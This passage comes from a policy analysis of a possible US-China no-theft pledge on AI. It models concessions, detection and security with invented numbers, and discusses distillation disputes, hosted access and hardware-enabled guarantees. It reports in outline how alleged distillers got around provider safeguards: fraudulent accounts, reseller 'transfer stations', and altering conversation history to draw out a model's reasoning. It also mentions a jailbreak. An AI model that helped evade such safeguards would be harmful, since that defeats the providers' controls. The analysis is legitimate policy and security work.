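- **Slow discovery.** Suppose that the leader always discovers theft, but only after two years. The follower can then steal twice before the deal ends and needs a concession of at least 4.66, more than the leader will pay. Fudenberg and Koh get a similar result when firms see each other's progress only after a delay. At moderate levels of risk, both firms can hold to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough.
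- **Costly monitoring.** In the example, detection is free. In Gan's game both countries pay for monitoring, and doubling its price rules out an agreement from the start. Here, at a detection probability of 0.75, a monitoring bill of slightly more than 0.1 a year for each side would do the same.
- **False accusations.** Suppose that the leader still catches three cheats in four, but once in 20 years accuses an honest follower and ends the deal. Both sides then expect the deal to be shorter and value it less. The follower needs 4.64, and the leader will pay only 4.25. Beijing's denial of the distillation charges in September suggests that mistaken or disputed accusations are a real danger.

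The range would also shrink if stealing became easier once the leader had dismissed its guards. If a cheating follower could close the whole six-month gap and the detection probability stayed the same, it would need at least 4.44 a year to stay honest.

### Better guards make a pledge cheaper

The leader can protect itself without the follower's consent by improving its security. If better security cuts the share of the gap that the follower closes from 80% to 20%, at the same cost of 0.4, the follower steals 1.2 a year. It loses 0.5 to the leader's theft and spends 0.7, so its net gain is 0, the same as under a pledge, and it would lose nothing by signing.

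Strong guards cut the leader's yearly loss from 5.0 to 1.4 without any agreement, while the pledge with weak guards would leave it losing at least 4.27 a year. Even if strong guards cost eight times as much as weak ones, they would still be slightly better for the leader than that pledge. A leader should therefore try to buy better security before it bargains.

Better guards also make a pledge easier to keep. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on computer chips that could help enforce agreements, argues that an AI agreement is more stable when breaking it first would do less to improve a side's chance of winning the race. Strong guards reduce that gain, provided the leader keeps them in place after signing. The table gives the same two conditions as before for four arrangements.

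| Guards | Least the follower needs | Most the leader will pay | Lowest workable detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, dropped after signing | 3.6 + 0.5/p | 4.48 | 57% |
| Weak, kept after signing | 4.0 + 0.5/p | 4.12 | No deal possible |
| Strong, dropped after signing | 0.5/p | 1.24 | 40% |
| Strong, kept after signing | 0.4 + 0.1/p | 0.88 | 21% |

Weak security wastes both sides' money, because a thief still takes 80%. Strong security uses up more than half of the joint saving, but it cuts a year's gain from cheating from 4.5 to 0.9, so the leader needs to catch only about one breach in five. In practice, strong security would probably also make theft easier to detect, because the laboratory would control and record access to its models.

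If the leader could get perfect guards at a reasonable price, it wouldn't need the pledge, because a promise not to take what one cannot take is worthless. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think it possible that developers, helped by AI, will learn to prevent cyberattacks reliably. But they also note that operations less ambitious than stealing model weights could erase much of a developer's lead. Guarding the weights doesn't stop an employee from describing a training method to a rival.

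Other work is more pessimistic. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that even stringent security would keep out a capable state. They add that if it did, a rival with no way to keep up might turn to military force. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a theoretical model of cyberattack and defence with AI. In the model, an extra unit of spending can at first achieve more for the defender than for the attacker. But the more the defender invests, the more each extra unit of the attacker's spending achieves, so this advantage can erode. If that is right, removing the last 20% of theft could cost far more than the first improvement did.

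The pledge is a modest supplement to strong but imperfect guards. If the detection probability is 0.5, the follower needs at least 0.6, and the leader, which also keeps paying for its guards, loses at least 1.0 a year instead of 1.4. The leader should pay for perfect guards instead if they cost less than about 0.8 more a year, and otherwise prefer the pledge.

Washington is already working on protections against AI theft without waiting for Beijing. In mid-November, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, signed a declaration on AI supply chains. They promised to work together against the theft or smuggling of AI technologies that could pose significant national security risks, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China has promised nothing in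 return and objects to closed groupings of this kind. If the partners' measures work, China will gain less from theft and should ask for less in return for a pledge.

### What an honest leader risks

*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, warns against signing any formal AI agreement with Beijing. It argues that agreements that are hard to verify constrain the side that honours them and help the side that doesn't. One of its two examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship building. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built freely, while the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The other example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

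The Soviet case is more worrying for a no-theft pledge. If the leader dismisses its weak guards and delivers a concession worth 4.4 a year while the follower secretly keeps stealing, the leader loses 9.2 a year, compared with 5.0 without a deal. The detection probability both sides assumed when they signed may also turn out to be too high, and the leader would be the last to find out.

The promise itself adds almost nothing to that loss, because the honest leader gives up only 0.2 a year by not stealing. Nearly all of the damage comes from the concession it has made and the thefts it has stopped guarding against, and it can limit both. If it keeps strong guards in place and makes a concession worth 0.7 a year, it loses 2.3 a year when the follower cheats, compared with 1.4 without a deal. It can also deliver the concession in yearly instalments and stop when it finds a breach. An open exit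 like Japan's would then do little harm, because the leader would not have reorganised its defences around the pledge.

R Street's point about verification is also weaker for theft than for limits on research. R Street argues that an AI programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it, which is a good reason to doubt a promise to slow down. But a theft happens in the victim's own systems, where the victim can look for traces without inspecting Chinese laboratories. Tracing the thief to a government is harder, and an employee who takes a training method to a competitor in his head may leave no trace. Theft of model weights is therefore probably easier to detect than theft of algorithmic secrets, which makes a pledge on weights easier to enforce.

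## What counts as theft, and whom each definition favours

The two sides would write different definitions of theft into a pledge. The example above treated everything the follower takes as one sum of 4.8 units a year, but the follower takes technology in several ways, some plainly criminal and others close to ordinary business. How much the follower would give up by signing depends on which of these the pledge bans.

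### Break-ins, insiders and recruits

Copying weights by breaking into a developer's systems is the easiest kind of theft to define, because nobody outside the company has permission to take the file. China would give up far more than the United States by renouncing it, since American developers keep their best weights secret and Chinese developers publish most of theirs. Beijing could also accept this ban with the least embarrassment, because no government publicly defends such break-ins.

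In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping set a precedent by agreeing that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property meant to give companies a commercial advantage. The same wording would leave a large gap in an AI pledge. An intelligence service that copied a model to search for software flaws would not be seeking a commercial advantage, yet it could then give the file to a company. An AI pledge would therefore have to ban copying weights, whatever the purpose.

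Algorithmic secrets are more likely to leak through an employee whom a foreign state has paid, persuaded or threatened. The follower gives up more here too, but the difference is smaller because Chinese companies that publish their weights still keep some training methods secret. Proving theft is the harder problem, because a method passed on in conversation looks the same as one the follower's researchers worked out themselves.

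Hiring a rival's staff may be the one route where a ban would hurt the leader more than the trailing power. American laboratories recruit from all over the world and employ many researchers who studied in China. China also gains from hiring, because people who have worked in a leading laboratory bring judgement that documents do not convey, but more talent has probably moved to the United States. Neither government is likely to want a treaty that restricts whom its companies can employ. A workable pledge would let people change jobs but forbid them to take files and code with them.

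### The distillation dispute

A developer can distill a rival's model without breaking in, by querying it through the same paid service as any other customer. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems, and American companies also refuse many customers because of their location. A Chinese developer that wants this output therefore has to hide its identity.

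Some Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale, if the American companies are right. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

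The governments joined the dispute in the spring and summer. In the April memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns, Michael Kratsios also wrote that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. In July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he accused the company of building it with know-how from Anthropic's Fable 5. China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July that the charge had no factual basis and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. In a note on its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observes that the ministry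 denied the practice and called it widespread in both countries in the same statement.

The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), from the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) and the FBI. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and reached the models through resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development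 strategy.

They were more cautious about the Chinese state, saying it was "likely" aware of the campaigns but not alleging that Beijing had ordered or paid for them. The distinction matters for a pledge between governments because, under the 2015 wording, a state that knowingly lets its companies carry on has not clearly broken its word.

The advisory is careless with model names and dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. Later versions of V3 may explain some of this, but the dates as printed cannot all be right. The timing also casts doubt on the claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data for K3. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus,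 points out that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. It quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who thinks there was no time. Since access was "restored", some users evidently had the model earlier, so the dates weaken the accusation without disproving it. The account figures Anthropic published in February are better evidence that large campaigns took place, though they also come from an interested party.

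Beijing answered the next day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce called distillation a common and neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and said the allegations had no factual or legal basis. It accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also accused Washington of lending state support to "unfair terms" such as broad geographic restrictions. The ministry said China was willing to discuss AI risks on equal terms, but would take countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese companies.

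### Why the leader wants distillation banned and the follower does not

Washington has a reasonable argument. American developers pay for enormous training runs and recover the money by selling access. A rival that buys a few million answers, trains a cheaper model on them and publishes the weights takes customers from the company that paid for the research. Just Security argues that distillation also undercuts American chip controls, since a developer that learns from a stronger model needs fewer chips of its own, and that a distilled model may lack the original's safety restrictions. It also reports that the Chinese armed forces have signed dozens of procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. The use of 24,000 fake accounts weakens the claim that this is normal commerce, since customers who believe they are entitled to a service do not usually need false identities to get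 it.

Beijing's argument is also stronger than Washington admits. The technique is legal, and the rule that Chinese developers break is usually a clause in a company's terms of use. Just Security itself calls it a "novel" question whether systematically extracted answers count as trade secrets, and it accepts that American laboratories trained their own models on data scraped from the internet. Much of the activity has also taken place in the open, which suggests that those involved did not consider it theft. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University explained how they had turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model.

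The charge of double standards is weaker because an American company that distils a Chinese open-weight model is generally using something the developer chose to give away. A pledge that banned distillation against the developer's wishes would therefore restrict almost only Chinese companies, even though the same wording would apply to both countries.

How much China would give up depends on how much of its companies' progress comes from distillation, and people close to the matter disagree. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute argues that distillation matters less each year, because if copying answers were enough, every laboratory would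 already be at the frontier. Even Scott Bessent said on the day of the advisory that the Chinese could never get ahead by distilling American models, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). His remark fits Gan's model, in which diffusion lets the follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it.

A delay at Z.AI offers some evidence of what distillation is worth. In October Anthropic added safeguards to Claude, including one that stops users from altering the conversation history to draw out the model's reasoning (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but has not. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly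 on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. New American limits on Chinese use of overseas data centres could push the release into 2027, so the delay does not cleanly measure the value of distillation. In the meantime Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's planned size and which the company says can match much larger models.

If that report is accurate, distillation saved Z.AI time, but the company kept going without it. The safeguards also put Washington in the position of the better-guarded leader in the earlier example. The more distillation American companies can block on their own, the less China gives up by renouncing it, and the less Washington should concede in return.

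### Why open weights need little protection

A mutual pledge offers each side protection in return for restraint, but that protection is worth little to a developer that publishes its weights, often in the hope that people will copy them. Chinese developers have gained a large audience by publishing theirs. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models had more weekly use than American ones for 19 weeks in a row, according to the state newspaper Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, China's Ministry of Commerce noted with approval that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models (*MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*). A government that boasts about foreigners using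 its companies' models will not place much value on a promise that foreigners won't take them.

The pledge would still benefit China by protecting unpublished training methods, models that companies keep for their own use, and factory technology in fields such as robotics. This protection would become more valuable if Chinese developers stopped releasing their strongest models openly, and there are already signs of this. For now, American promises to respect Chinese secrets would be a small part of Beijing's reason for signing.

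### What a broad ban would cost the leader

The leader also has something to lose if the pledge covers every kind of spying on the other side's AI programme. American intelligence agencies have good reasons to find out how far China has got. A leader that wants to pause for safety research, as in Gan's model, has to know how large its lead is. CAISI can test the models that Chinese companies release, but without China's cooperation, the US can learn about models that a laboratory or the army keeps to itself only through espionage and informed guesswork.

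Washington would also need spies to enforce the pledge, because the theft of a training method may go unnoticed until someone learns how the rival laboratory is using it. If Washington gave up spying on Chinese laboratories, it would therefore be less likely to detect a breach.

China would lose less from such a ban. American companies announce a great deal about their progress because they compete for customers and investors. Anthropic, for example, announced what Claude Mythos could do while withholding the model. Chinese intelligence would still want to know what American companies have not announced, but it can start from a much fuller public record.

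Beijing might ask for a ban on all hacking into the other side's networks, which would hurt Washington even more. Reports early in the year described talks between the US Department of War and leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids and other sensitive networks. Xinhua's *China will ensure its cyber security with all measures necessary* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, asked about the talks, promised to protect the country's cyber security by all necessary measures. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary cites a June report that the NSA was preparing Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations. These plans concern infrastructure and warfare more than AI progress, but they suggest that Washington would refuse any draft that restricted its intelligence agencies' activity in Chinese networks generally.

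An exception to the pledge could let each side keep spying to measure the other's progress. But an intruder looking for test results may use the same access as one looking for weights. A victim that finds an intruder in its network can't be sure what the intruder came for, and a thief that gets caught can claim to have been measuring progress. The same access could also help a state sabotage the other's programme. The exception should therefore depend on what the intruder takes. Each side could learn the other's test results, computing cluster sizes and release plans, but could not copy its weights, code or training methods.

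### Three drafts compared

The earlier example shows how the choice of scope changes the bargain. Suppose distillation supplies 2.8 of the 4.8 units the follower takes each year, and copied weights and secrets supply the other 2.0. The 0.5 the leader takes comes entirely from secrets. Suppose also that knowing the rival's progress, which the example has so far left out, is worth 1.0 a year to the leader and 0.3 to the follower, and does not harm the side being observed. These numbers are also invented. For simplicity, every draft of the pledge saves each side the same 0.7 on guarding and stealing as before.

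- **The narrow draft** bans copying weights and taking secrets, by break-in or through insiders.
- **The broad draft** also bans distillation against the developer's wishes and spying on the rival's progress.
- **The broad draft with an exception** bans distillation but allows spying on progress.

Under the narrow draft, the follower gives up 2.0, no longer loses 0.5 to the leader's theft and saves 0.7, so it needs a concession of at least 0.8. The leader keeps the 2.0 it used to lose, saves 0.7 and gives up 0.5, so it will concede up to 2.2. The table repeats these calculations for the other drafts. Its last column adds the compliance condition, valuing future years as before.

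| Draft | Least the follower would accept | Most the leader would pay | Lowest detection probability for a lasting deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 | 2.2 | 16% |
| Broad | 3.9 | 4.0 | No deal possible |
| Broad with an exception | 3.6 | 5.0 | 57% |

The flat broad ban is the worst of the three. It deprives both sides of intelligence they value and gives the leader its own reason to cheat. Even if each side could detect every breach, the follower would need to be paid about 4.4 a year to comply, and the leader would pay no more than about 3.5.

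Of the other two drafts, the leader would prefer the broad one with an exception if the concession were small, because it protects more. The follower would prefer the narrow draft, which lets its companies go on distilling. If American spying on its progress hurt the follower more than the 0.3 it gains from its own spying, it would prefer the flat ban to the broad draft with an exception, and it might well object to a clause that seems to license American espionage.

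The leader's preference for a broad definition fades once it has to make a concession in return. If the two sides settle on a concession halfway between their limits, each gains 0.7 a year under either the narrow draft or the broad draft with an exception. The narrow draft requires a concession of 1.5 instead of 4.3, and it lasts with far weaker detection because a year of cheating gains the follower 1.7 instead of 4.5. The broad draft is worth the larger concession only if distillation hurts the leader more than it helps the follower. American officials who worry about chip controls and lost customers may well think it does, but nobody has measured whether they are right.

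If the follower's developers published everything, the follower would need at least 1.7 a year, instead of 0.8, to accept the narrow pledge. It would have no secrets to steal, so the pledge would neither protect it from theft nor let it cut back on security.

The narrow draft is also easier to enforce. A government can order its own intelligence service to stop breaking into laboratories, but to stop distillation Beijing would have to police Chinese companies and universities that its industrial policy encourages to use the technique. American companies may spot a disguised account within days, but tracing it to a company is harder, and showing that the state allowed it is harder still. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models when R1 came out in January 2025, according to Just Security. More than a year and a half later, the American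 agencies could say only that Beijing was probably aware of such campaigns.

A workable compromise would ban deceptive access to models but not distillation itself. Neither state would let its companies use false accounts to get around a developer's refusal, and each would have to act within a fixed time once the other supplied evidence. China has shown some sign of interest. According to an American official quoted by Reuters, Chinese regulators defended distillation in talks with American officials in Chengdu in July, and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

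As long as American companies refuse customers in China, Chinese developers cannot openly buy access to American models, so a ban on using disguised accounts would in effect ban them from distilling those models at all. The Chinese commerce ministry's complaint about geographic restrictions therefore has substance. To secure such a clause, Washington would have to offer China as much as it would for the broad draft, or give Chinese companies some lawful way to buy access.

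## Offering access, shared benefits and safety knowledge in return

Lawful access to American models is one of three things that Washington could give Beijing in return for a pledge. It could also share some of the income that AI earns, or pass on what it knows about making AI safe and secure. (Relaxing limits on chips would be a different kind of offer, because Washington would be lifting a restriction instead of handing something over.)

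Each offer raises the same four questions: what it is worth to China, what the United States loses by making it, whether it helps China catch up, and whether the United States can take it back if China cheats.

### Renting a model instead of stealing it

Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude are using a hosted model. The weights stay on computers the developer controls, and customers send questions and get back answers. The developer can watch for misuse, set limits and close accounts. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses a stricter version called structured access, in which the developer also limits how far customers can change the model's behaviour.

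For many users, renting access to a model is as good as having a copy. A Chinese software company that wants a better coding assistant doesn't need the weights if it can buy the answers at a reasonable price. Armed forces and intelligence services would still want their own copy, because a host can see what its customers ask, and no military planner would send a list of targets to a rival's server. According to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days to help it detect abuse. Renting out released models also doesn't protect training methods or unreleased models.

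Washington can't get much in return for access to last year's models, because the value of access depends on how new the model is. With China six months behind, Chinese users who could rent the best American model from the day of its release would get the same 7-point advantage on Epoch AI's index as if China had stolen it. If they had to wait three months, the advantage would be halved, and after six months it would be gone.

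Access to models new enough to be valuable would also speed up China's AI research. A researcher can write and debug training code with a rented model as easily as with a stolen one. The hypothetical GPT-8 that makes AI research five times faster would do so for any laboratory that could rent enough of it. Washington could try to exclude AI developers and sell only to hospitals, banks and car makers, but it would be hard to separate AI developers from other customers. Alibaba, for example, is an online retailer, a cloud provider and an AI developer.

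### What Chinese users can reach now

American companies officially refuse customers in China. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all excluded the country from their websites and programming interfaces, according to Dennis and colleagues. Beijing, for its part, has not approved any American model for use in China. But American models are popular among Chinese researchers and company experts, who reach them through overseas proxies, and the authorities have implicitly tolerated this, according to MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026).

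This makes lawful access less valuable as a concession. An engineer who already uses Claude through a proxy would gain only a more reliable service and an end to the risk of a ban. Beijing may not want the offer either. MacCarthy reports that the authorities recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that allow American surveillance, and he expects a wider crackdown. Yet the Chinese commerce ministry objects to American geographic restrictions as unfair. Beijing seems to want the restrictions lifted but not to want its companies to depend on American models.

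Events in June gave it a good reason to avoid such dependence. Days after Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government used export control law to order the company to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers to be sure of complying. Its other models kept running.

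The government gave little explanation for the controls. Anthropic said officials had mentioned a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, but had given only verbal evidence of a narrow one. Verdict reports that the company thought the flaws the jailbreak exposed were minor and that other public models could find similar ones. By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government had still not told the company why it imposed them.

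MacCarthy calls this power a "kill switch". Its speed is useful for a no-theft pledge because Washington could end access on the day it discovers a theft. But Washington may also end access for reasons unrelated to theft. Although the June suspension lasted less than three weeks, a company that had built its customer service on Fable 5 would have had no service during that time. A careful Chinese company would therefore keep a domestic model ready. It would then lose less if Washington withdrew access as a punishment, so the threat would deter it less.

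Dennis and colleagues warn that a state that plans around shared benefits can end up more vulnerable than before if the provider withdraws them, and that a provider could exploit this to extract other concessions. A pledge could reduce the problem by listing the grounds on which Washington may suspend access and requiring notice. But a president who believed a model endangered national security would probably suspend access anyway.

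### How much distillation the leader can tolerate

Offering hosted access makes stolen weights less attractive, but it also makes distillation easier, because distillers need only that access. Usage limits would stop only the biggest campaigns, since any allowance large enough for an ordinary business would also be enough for a small distillation project. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation in February had 16 million exchanges with Claude, but the Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 needed tens of thousands of examples at most.

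Lawful access could also make distillation easier to detect. Distillers and honest Chinese users now go through the same resellers. If ordinary customers could register under their own names, fewer would need resellers, and the remaining disguised traffic would look more suspicious. A registered company that broke the rules could also lose its contract.

The earlier example shows how much leakage a deal could bear. To sign the narrow pledge, which allows distillation, the follower needs a concession worth at least 0.8 units a year. Suppose that lawful access is worth 0.6 to the follower, on top of what it already gets through proxies. That is too little by itself. But a follower that can rent the leader's models also gains less from stealing them. If the stolen material is worth 0.6 less to it, a year's cheating gains 1.1 instead of 1.7. The condition for keeping its word becomes

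9p(T − 0.8) ≥ 1.1, or T ≥ 0.8 + 0.12/p,

where T is the total yearly concession and p the detection probability. With p at 0.5, the follower needs about 1.04 a year, compared with 1.18 if the leader paid in some other way.

Suppose that lawful access also lets the follower's developers distil an extra 0.5 a year. The concession is then worth 1.1 to the follower, which is enough for it to sign the pledge and keep it. The leader loses the extra 0.5, less whatever the new customers pay in fees. Since it would give up as much as 1.96 for a narrow pledge, it still gains substantially. Up to a point, the leakage that American officials fear is part of what the leader gives in return for the pledge.

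If the leader lost 2.2 a year to the leak, it would have gained nothing from the pledge. Gan's model shows the same problem in terms of time. If theft makes up a tenth of all diffusion and access adds another tenth, the follower catches up as fast as it would have without a deal. Access is a poor thing to offer in return for the broad pledge, which bans distillation, because it would give the follower the means to break its promise.

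### Sharing the income from AI

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things a state can share: the resources that go into building AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. They also distinguish three possible motives for sharing, which are to help poorer countries grow, to help them develop and control their own technology, and to advance the sharing state's geopolitical interests, for example by rewarding countries that follow safety rules.

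Only the geopolitical motive fits China well. China is one of the few countries that build the most advanced models, and it presents itself as a donor. Its Global AI Governance Initiative names "shared benefits" as one of three fundamental principles. Resources are also awkward to share with a rival, since they include chips, data, skilled people and information about training methods. Washington would be unlikely to give China training methods in return for a promise not to steal them.

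Money has the advantage that the recipient can spend it on anything. It would probably speed up China's AI less than technology of the same value, because export controls restrict China's supply of the best chips however much it can pay.

Sharing money could also weaken the motive to steal, because a state that loses less by coming second has less reason to steal its way to first place. In the invented numbers for Abraham and colleagues' race, the country that finishes first receives 10 and the other receives 2, and a country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by 2. If the winner had promised the loser 2, the prizes would be 8 and 4, and accelerating alone would gain only 1. Sharing technology can have the opposite effect. Dennis and colleagues point to models of AI competition in which help narrows the gap enough to convince a trailing state that it has a chance in a race it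 would otherwise have stayed out of.

Making the winner pay is the hard part. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, asks AI companies to commit to giving away part of their profits above a very high threshold before any of them knows whether it will reach it. Early promises have not held up well under commercial pressure. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns and directed the excess to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to abandon this structure to attract investors. Governments are no more reliable. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. Congress seems very unlikely to vote to send China a share of American AI profits.

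Dennis and colleagues write that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it could offer restricted benefits to other powers, including rivals, to assure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. A lead of four to eight months does not amount to such dominance. A dominant United States would also have little to fear from breaking its word, so China would want the promise in a form that Washington could not easily revoke.

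Some benefits are much easier to share because the giver gains too. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data from tracking objects in space so that satellites don't collide. AI tools that detect disease outbreaks might be worth sharing for the same reason. Such projects cost little, but China would not give up a valuable source of technology in return for them.

### Conditions built into chips

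A leader might share more if the hardware enforced the conditions. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are proposed chips for enforcing agreements, explains how rival states could come to trust such a system. Each AI chip would have a guarantee processor, an extra component that can prove what the chip has done and restrict what it can do. A secure enclosure would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. In principle, a leader could then provide computing power on condition that nobody used it to train a model above an agreed size.

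Neither China nor the United States would trust an enclosure or processor designed by the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor for every device, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. Each bloc could also build an enclosure, one inside the other. They hope this duplication would raise the cost of the security measures only modestly, perhaps from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

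This arrangement would give the trailing state some bargaining power. Washington could not build a system that Beijing trusts without Beijing's help, and Aarne and Petrie think most policy goals require some assurance that all the relevant countries are following the rules. China could therefore refuse to join until it got something in return. Aarne and Petrie also consider guarantees to protect the balance of power or a state's sovereignty. These guarantees should appeal most to the side that expects to be weaker.

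The hardware is less suited to lending out a secret model. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors thoroughly test about one finished device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. But extracting a powerful model may take only one compromised device, and the chance of sampling that one is 0.1%. Other protections, such as cameras in the factories and random allocation of devices to buyers, would improve the odds. Even so, the system would work better against large secret training runs, which need many compromised chips, than against the theft of a model.

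Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could grow fairly quickly, but it would need an international body, factory inspections and a register of chips and data centres. Governments that want a pledge in the next year or two will have to do without it.

### What nuclear rivals taught each other

The United States has helped its rivals with dangerous technology before. In the 1960s it wanted Soviet nuclear weapons to be safe from accidents and unauthorised use, since a mistake on either side could start a war. One of the technologies it told the Soviet Union about was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code.

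*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares four cases in which the United States shared or withheld safety technology. It shared basic technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and more complex technology with Russia from the mid-1990s. It withheld complex technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan around 2000. Political hostility and fear of leaks don't fully explain the pattern, because the Soviet Union was a more dangerous enemy in 1962 than China was in 1995.

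Ding attributes this to the technology itself. A government can describe a simple idea, such as putting a coded lock on a weapon, in a speech or a document, and the other side's engineers can work out the rest. Complex systems depend on know-how that people pass on by working together. Engineers can only do this without revealing weapon secrets if they know and trust each other well enough to judge what to leave out. American and Russian scientists built that trust through years of joint work, but American and Chinese scientists did not build enough of it.

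From 1994, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories held exchanges on storing and monitoring nuclear material. The exchanges ended in 1999, the same year a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. If AI safety cooperation follows that precedent, an accusation of theft may end it before it leads to a no-theft pledge.

The relationship was also easier then. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that when scientific contacts resumed in the 1970s, China was a latecomer and eager to learn, while the United States was pre-eminent and eager to collaborate. A Chinese government that insists on discussing AI risks on equal terms is unlikely to accept the role of pupil again. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement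 even on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met in July at the centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

### Why safety knowledge cannot pay for a pledge

The AI counterpart of a nuclear lock might be a test for dangerous abilities, or a method of keeping a model from acting outside its instructions. Sharing some of this knowledge would speed up China's AI development. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for instance, grew partly out of safety research and then became a standard way to make chatbots more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the nuclear locks to argue that Washington may again want, for its own sake, to make a competitor safer. It suggests avoiding technical cooperation and keeping to subjects such as risk management protocols and incident reporting.

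Following that advice keeps the risk low but leaves little to trade. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents without any promise about theft, so Washington can no longer offer Beijing the channel in return for one. If advice on risk management were worth 0.2 units a year to China, it would cover a quarter of the 0.8 that the narrow pledge requires.

Safety knowledge is also a weak bargaining tool because Washington wants China to have it. If American officials believe that a badly controlled Chinese model could cause a disaster in the United States, they should explain how to prevent it whether or not China signs a pledge. Beijing would know this and would not sign in exchange for the explanation. It also would not fear losing the help if it broke the pledge, since Washington would raise its own risk by stopping.

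Advice on guarding models against thieves might be worth more to China. MacCarthy reports that Beijing is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. Chinese companies will then have files worth protecting from criminals and foreign spies, including American ones, so the NSA would probably object to teaching Chinese laboratories about security. In the earlier example, knowing the rival's progress was worth 1.0 a year to the leader, and good Chinese security would put much of that at risk.

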